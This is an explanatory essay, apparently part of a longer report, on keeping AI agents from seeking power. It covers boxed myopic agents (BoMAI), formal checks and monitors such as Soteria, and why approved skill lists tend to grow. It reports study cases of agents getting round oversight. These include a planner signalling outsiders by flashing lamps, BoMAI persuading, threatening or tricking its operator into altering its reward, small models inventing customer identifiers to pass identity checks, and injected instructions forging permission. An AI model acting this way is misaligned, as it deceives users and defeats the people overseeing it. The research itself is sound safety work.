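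Whether a restriction holds depends more on what the planner's outputs can affect than on how many subgoals it is allowed. A planner that controls lamps in a street-facing window could in principle flash a message in Morse code, and someone outside might act on it. Designers could prevent this by putting the lamps where no one would read them as a message, or by using a planner too simple to compose one. An agent made safe in this way does only one job, so a chess program, for example, can't arrange a tournament.

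### An agent with no use for power outside its room

*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) describes a theoretical agent, BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence), that runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. The agent prints text on a screen, and the operator types replies and gives it rewards. It tries to maximise only the reward it receives during the current session, or episode. If the operator opens the door, the episode ends and the agent gets no reward for any remaining steps.

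BoMAI can affect the outside world only through what the operator does after leaving, and by then it has received all the reward it is trying to maximise. Money, computers or influence outside the room therefore can't help it. The argument relies on several assumptions:

- No information leaves the room while the door is closed, and nobody has tampered with the computer.
- The agent's initial set of hypotheses includes a correct model of the world. It also includes the true policy of a human mentor, who chooses the agent's actions in some episodes so that it can learn.
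- Any sufficiently accurate model in which the agent's influence on the outside world could change its current reward needs more memory than a correct model.

The last assumption addresses a problem with how the agent learns where its rewards come from. Two models might fit its experience equally well, one in which the reward is the number the operator enters and one in which it is whatever number ends up in the computer's memory. An agent that believed the second model might try to trick the operator into having someone alter the memory later.

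BoMAI therefore gives less initial weight to models that need more memory to predict what happens during an episode. The weight is proportional to β^ℓ, where ℓ is the number of memory cells the model needs and β is between 0 and 1. With β = ½, a model that needs 20 extra cells starts with about a millionth of the weight, other things being equal. Cohen and colleagues call a model benign if nothing the agent causes outside the room can affect its reward in the current episode. They prove that, as β approaches 0, the probability that the agent eventually uses only benign models approaches 1. They also prove that BoMAI eventually earns at least as much reward per episode as the human mentor would.

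BoMAI has no approved list and can print any text up to a fixed length. It would fail the closure test, because the operator could leave the room and do something harmful that the agent suggested. Its safety comes from isolation and a limited objective, which remove the reason to seek power outside the room. Subgoal restriction instead leaves the planner's incentives unchanged and tries to remove its means of seeking power.

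The theorem gives no number of episodes after which the agent becomes safe. For the period before that, Cohen and colleagues argue only informally that the agent should learn early that opening the door ends its rewards, before it knows enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans. The algorithm is also impractical because it has to consider an enormous range of possible worlds. *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021), a later version of the work, reaches the same conclusion about safety under the stated assumptions and still describes the agent as impractical.

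Even if engineers could build BoMAI, it would earn reward for answers that convince the operator, whether or not they are correct. It might also try to threaten the operator, although Cohen and colleagues think the operator could defeat most threats by leaving the room and doing nothing. Because its objective is limited, BoMAI could suggest a plan for running a company but would have no incentive to make sure the plan worked after the operator left.

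### What checks cost in completed tasks

In some recent tests, agents completed more tasks with formal checks than without them.

*Soteria* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that resembles an approved list with a closure test. A language model builds its plan from a library of procedures that software has already verified, such as cancelling a booking. Before the agent acts, a program checks that every path through the plan obeys a set of formal rules. A monitor then blocks any action that would break a rule, and the agent can see from the plan what it can do instead. The table gives the results for Claude Opus 4.6, the strongest of the four models tested, on airline and retail customer service and on longer tasks with files and documents.

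| Tasks | Completed without checks | Completed without checks or violations | Completed with Soteria | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 64% | 52% | 88% | $0.32 → $0.80 |
| Retail | 54% | 47% | 90% | $0.37 → $0.64 |
| Files and documents | 30% | 12% | 19% | $0.97 → $0.43 |

With Soteria, the share of tasks completed rose in nine of the 12 comparisons across the four models and three sets of tasks, fell in two and stayed the same in one. Both falls were on the file and document tasks. Without checks, Opus 4.6 completed 13 of the 43 tasks in this set, but broke a rule in eight of those 13. With Soteria, it completed eight, all within the rules. That is five fewer tasks completed overall, but three more completed within the rules.

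Soteria also gives the agent a plan to follow, so the gains don't show that blocking actions makes it more capable. To separate the two effects on the airline tasks, He et al. added the monitor to an agent that already had verified plans. Completion rose from 54% to 60% for GPT-5.4-mini and stayed at 62% for Gemini 3 Flash. The six-point rise amounts to only three of the 50 tasks, so blocking seems to have had little effect on completion.

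Soteria recorded no violations, but the monitor enforces the same rules that define a violation. Writing those rules took a few hours for each set of tasks. When the researchers audited the results, they corrected some rules and added others that were missing. An airline's policy already exists in writing, but nobody has an equivalent document that defines power.

*The Verifier Tax* (2026) reports a much worse outcome with two small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B, on similar customer service tasks. Its checks stopped up to 94% of the actions that broke the rules, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks safely. After a block, they recovered in at most 21% of cases, and almost never in complex retail tasks. They often invented customer identifiers to get past a required identity check. These small models might have completed few tasks safely even without the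 checks, so the 5% figure doesn't show how much blocking reduced safe completion. Dantas and colleagues found no independent replication and rate the evidence for such a reduction as very uncertain.

Part of the difference may come from what happens after a refusal. Baheri and Wei also tested their filter with small, older language models. When the filter blocked an action, it asked the model for another. One model with 3 billion parameters kept changing file permissions before it had confirmation. After a refusal, it often got the confirmation, and its success rate rose from 3.3% without the filter to 38.7% with it. A model with 7 billion parameters succeeded 55.3% of the time with or without the filter. A block may therefore do little to lower an agent's success rate if the agent can find a permitted route to the same result.

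Other recent results are mostly favourable. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) checked actions while the model was generating them, so that the model could back up and write a different action. All its agents obeyed the rules, and in almost every test they completed more tasks within the rules than agents with other safeguards or none. *Think Before You Act* (2026) checked selected actions by 11 agents before those actions took effect. The checks made the agents more reliable on telecoms and tool-calling tasks but had mixed effects on airline tasks.

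Designers can also hide tools until the agent needs them. *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (Iyer and Suresh Babu, 2026) lets an agent see a risky tool only if the tool is on a shortest route to its goal and there is trusted evidence of permission. For example, the email-sending tool appears only after the agent has a confirmed recipient. On the paper's own benchmark, agents still completed the tasks that needed risky tools, and hidden instructions in the material they read couldn't make them use a tool they couldn't see. The protection failed when those instructions could forge the evidence of permission.

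Iyer and Suresh Babu label the risk of each tool separately, and they acknowledge that harmless tools may become dangerous in combination. In the office example, someone could have good reasons to approve the port on Monday and the account on Thursday, and never notice that the agent already has a machine.

These studies show that agents can often obey clear rules about refunds, bookings and files without losing much capability, but none of them measures power-seeking. A rule against gaining power would probably interfere with ordinary work more often, because many tasks benefit from money, access and information.

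### Why lists tend to grow

A restriction is easiest to defend before anyone depends on the agent. Once people use it, they see every task it can't do but not the harm that a missing subgoal prevented. For example, the owner of a SPARK robot with only the five basic motions would soon ask for a skill that opens drawers. A company whose agent can't open network ports may also lose customers to a competitor whose agent can. Since no goal space can both exclude an outcome and do well at every task, some useful task will always justify adding another subgoal. The planner may add to this pressure by often reporting that it lacks a skill.

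Suppose the office designers delete "open a network port" and confirm that the remaining 12 states are safe. A year later, staff ask for a new subgoal, "connect the printer", and a reviewer approves it because printers seem harmless. But the agent has to open the port to connect the printer, so the closure is back to 24 states, two of which contain a networked machine with its own account. Repeating the calculation would reveal this in seconds if someone had recorded that connecting the printer opens a port.
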